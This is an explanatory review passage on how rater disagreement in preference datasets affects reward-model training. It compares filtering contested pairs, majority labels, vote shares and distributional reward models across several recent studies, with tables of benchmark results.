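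The balanced set produced the most accurate reward model, and the lowest-agreement set clearly produced the worst. When the researchers used the reward models to train summarisers, the one trained on the high-agreement set brought no improvement on two of three measures of overlap with reference summaries. They suggest that the two options in a pair everyone agrees on differ in obvious ways, so a model can learn to tell them apart by superficial features.

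The advantage of the balanced set is uncertain because the random set had nearly the same spread of agreement but produced a rather different model. Gooding and Mansoor compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries, using a correlation that runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. On factual consistency, the random set's model reached 0.69 and the balanced set's only 0.35. Most of that gap must come from something other than the level of agreement. The lowest-agreement model did worst on all four qualities the experts rated, which is less surprising, since labels on evenly split pairs give almost no information about which summary is better.

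Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues ran a similar test on control tasks in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). Fifty people judged each pair of clips of a simulated figure learning to stand, walk or run. The researchers dropped pairs that people could not judge, which left 173 per task. They trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. The table shows how much reward the figure then earned, relative to one trained directly on the task's true reward.

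| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Choosing the pairs with the highest agreement did worse than choosing at random in two tasks, and its small advantage in the third was within a standard deviation. But each label was the majority choice of 50 people. If 70 percent of potential raters favour a clip, a majority of 50 will almost always favour it too, so these labels contained few errors for a filter to remove. The experiment therefore shows that closely matched pairs are useful in training, but provides little evidence about whether mislabelled pairs do harm.

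Another result from the same study suggests why close pairs are useful. In the first round of training, the crowd's labels produced better movement than labels calculated from the true reward, although the two matched on only 58 to 75 percent of pairs. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because the crowd's labels included ties, which express weaker preferences, while the calculated labels had no ties.

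A split vote, like a tie, shows that two scores are close. Suppose raters divide evenly between a long answer and a short one that makes the same points. A model trained on that pair learns that the extra length adds nothing. If the developer removes such pairs, the longer answer may win most of the remaining ones because it also contains more information, and the model may learn to reward length itself. The split pair would be worth keeping even if every rater chose at random, so better results with contested pairs are not evidence that raters have stable differences.

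### Majority labels and vote shares

A developer can keep contested pairs and train on the share of raters who chose each response. If three of four raters choose A, the label for A is 75 percent instead of 100. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of label on several datasets. The table gives its results for Bradley–Terry models trained on MultiPref.

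| Model size (parameters) | RewardBench accuracy, vote shares | RewardBench accuracy, majority labels | PPE-P Brier score, vote shares | PPE-P Brier score, majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.248 | 0.288 |
| 3 billion | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| 8 billion | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.234 | 0.275 |

RewardBench and PPE-P are benchmarks for reward models. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A model that always predicted 50 percent would score 0.25.

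Neither majority labels nor vote shares consistently produce more accurate reward models. On RewardBench, majority labels did better for the two smaller models and worse for the largest. On HelpSteer3, vote shares did better at both 1 and 3 billion parameters.

The 1-billion-parameter model trained on vote shares did worse than chance on RewardBench, so differences of a few points deserve little weight. Majority labels have a clearer effect on confidence. On PPE-P, all three models trained on them have worse Brier scores than a constant answer of 50 percent would, as one would expect if majority voting stretches the gaps between rewards. Fang and colleagues discarded every pair with an exactly even vote, so the comparison leaves out the most contested pairs.

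*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on chatbots designed to be engaging, tests filtering more directly. Three raters judged each pair, and the researchers trained reward models on only the unanimous pairs, on all the labels, or on one random label per pair. They concluded that data with lower agreement was effective for training, but that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter standards.

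Filtering the test data can also raise a model's measured accuracy without improving the model. Their models trained on unanimous pairs predicted 59 to 61 percent of randomly chosen labels, but 71 to 73 percent of labels on unanimous test pairs. A developer who filtered both the training and the test data could see accuracy rise by ten points or more and wrongly credit the cleaner training labels.

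*ResponseRank* uses agreement to rank pairs instead of removing them. It trains the reward model towards a larger score gap on pairs where all four MultiPref raters agreed than on pairs where they were divided. Averaged over 30 runs, this raised accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark by 3 percentage points over an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and it matched that model's final result with about 30 percent fewer pairs. Ranking pairs at random brought no such gain on that benchmark. Ranking them by whether raters called their preference slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which could be chance. Agreement therefore helps indicate the size of the gap, but it would do so whether votes were close because raters were unsure or because they had opposing preferences.

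### Score gaps on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues examined how ordinary reward models score pairs on which raters disagree. They trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, once with majority labels and once with every rater's label, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. They report that the gaps between the two responses' scores were similar in contested and agreed pairs, even when the models had trained on every label. Ideally, the two responses in a contested pair would get similar scores.

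The resemblance is not exact. In a related model that predicts HelpSteer2's combined helpfulness scores, the average gap was 1.57 points where raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 where most saw a tie, and 1.22 on contested pairs, about halfway between the other two. It was 1.34 on pairs where raters strongly preferred opposite responses.

Zhang and colleagues use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a model picks out these strongly contested pairs. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen strongly contested pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the Bradley–Terry models, they treated a small gap as a sign of disagreement. AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

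This result counts against the simple account in which raters share the same scores and choose inconsistently only when two responses score close together. If that were right, contested pairs would have small score gaps, and a good model's gaps would help identify them. The result fits better with mistakes that are equally common on all pairs, or with stable disagreements between raters about very different responses, such as an answer and a refusal. But these models predicted only about two-thirds of raters' choices, so they may have estimated the gaps badly.

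### Predicting a spread of rewards

Zhang and colleagues also trained *distributional* reward models, which predict a range of scores for each response instead of one number. One version predicts an average and a variance, and learns to match the mix of preferences the raters gave. It counts a difference of less than half a point between two responses as a tie, a difference of up to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Another version predicts how many raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5, and flags responses likely to receive the extreme scores.

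The best distributional models reached an AUROC of 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, each about 0.16 higher than a Bradley–Terry model, and predicted raters' choices about as accurately as the Bradley–Terry models did. Richer labels may explain part of the gain on MultiPref, since the Bradley–Terry models were not trained on ties or preference strength. Richer labels cannot explain all of the gain on HelpSteer2, because a single-score model trained on the same individual ratings scored only 0.48.

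Purely random slips could not be predicted from the text, so these results suggest that some responses are more divisive than others. Raters may disagree because of taste, as with a joke, or because of difficulty, as with a long proof where mistakes are easy to miss. The predictions are only modestly accurate, since at 0.65 the model puts the two pairs in the wrong order about a third of the time.

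The variance is also hard to interpret because choices between two responses can't identify it, as Fang and colleagues prove. Doubling every average score and every standard deviation leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The researchers fix the scale by adding labels that mark whether each response clears a low and a high quality threshold. On MultiPref, these labels raised the 8-billion-parameter model's RewardBench accuracy from 78 percent to as much as 83 percent. But the labels came from other AI models, one of which scores 93 percent on RewardBench, so the improvement may come from imitating a more accurate model.

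Even a perfect estimate of the variance would not show whether scores differ between people or between occasions for the same person. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) has the same limitation. It trains a group of reward models to reproduce the share of raters who prefer each response, so if 70 percent of votes go to A, the models that favour A should hold about 70 percent of the group's weight. The group then looks like a population of people with lasting differences, even if every real rater was wavering between the two responses.

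*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) models only disagreement about how much better one response is, not which one is better. Its method removes examples whose quality labels contradict the recorded preference, and keeps those where raters prefer the same response but differ over whether the other is "normal" or "bad".

### Why developers still filter

Wang and colleagues dropped pairs with widely spread ratings from *HelpSteer2-Preference* because they could not confidently estimate a true preference. In 22 percent of the data, the average rating rounded to zero, and they regarded these labels as low-confidence and a possible source of noise. They give the example of a pair where two raters slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other. If disagreement were random error, the majority label on such a pair would still be as reliable as a single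 vote.

A reward model trained on the remaining data scored 94.1 percent on RewardBench, the highest of more than 140 models in October 2024. Filtering is therefore compatible with excellent results, but the researchers did not train a matching model on the dropped pairs. Giving strong preferences more weight raised accuracy from 91.5 to 92.7 percent without removing any more pairs.

Filtering out contested pairs remains common. *Omni-Reward* (2025), which includes a benchmark for reward models, removed 15 percent of its samples because raters could not reach a consensus. The case for filtering is stronger in a benchmark than in training data, since a test question needs a defensible answer.

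*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) provides the best evidence that some labels are plain mistakes. It used two reward models together to decide which existing labels to keep and which to reverse. People agreed with 86 percent of the labels it kept and 92 percent of the reversals. When people reject a label that consistently, the pair was never really contested, and reversing the label corrects an error. The results depend heavily on the filter, though. When one older reward model replaced the two, people agreed with only 57 percent of the reversals.

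### The same votes from different workforces

A gain from filtering does not show that the removed votes were errors. Suppose 84 percent of raters always pick A and the other 16 percent always pick B. If the developer keeps only comparisons on which all three raters agree, more than 99 percent of the remaining labels favour A. The reward model will score higher on any benchmark that uses majority labels, even though the removed votes expressed firm preferences.

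As explained earlier, a workforce in which every rater picks A 84 percent of the time would produce the same votes. Filtering, majority voting and training on vote shares all start from those votes, so each method produces the same reward model for both workforces, apart from sampling error. We therefore can't tell which workforce supplied the labels by comparing the models.

If raters judged the same pairs more than once, a developer could compare two filters. One would remove pairs on which raters change their own answers, and the other would remove pairs on which raters answer consistently but disagree with each other. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes close to using the first filter, since it tests models only on strong preferences because participants often failed to repeat their slight ones. Its data can't be used to test the second filter because each pair has only one rater.
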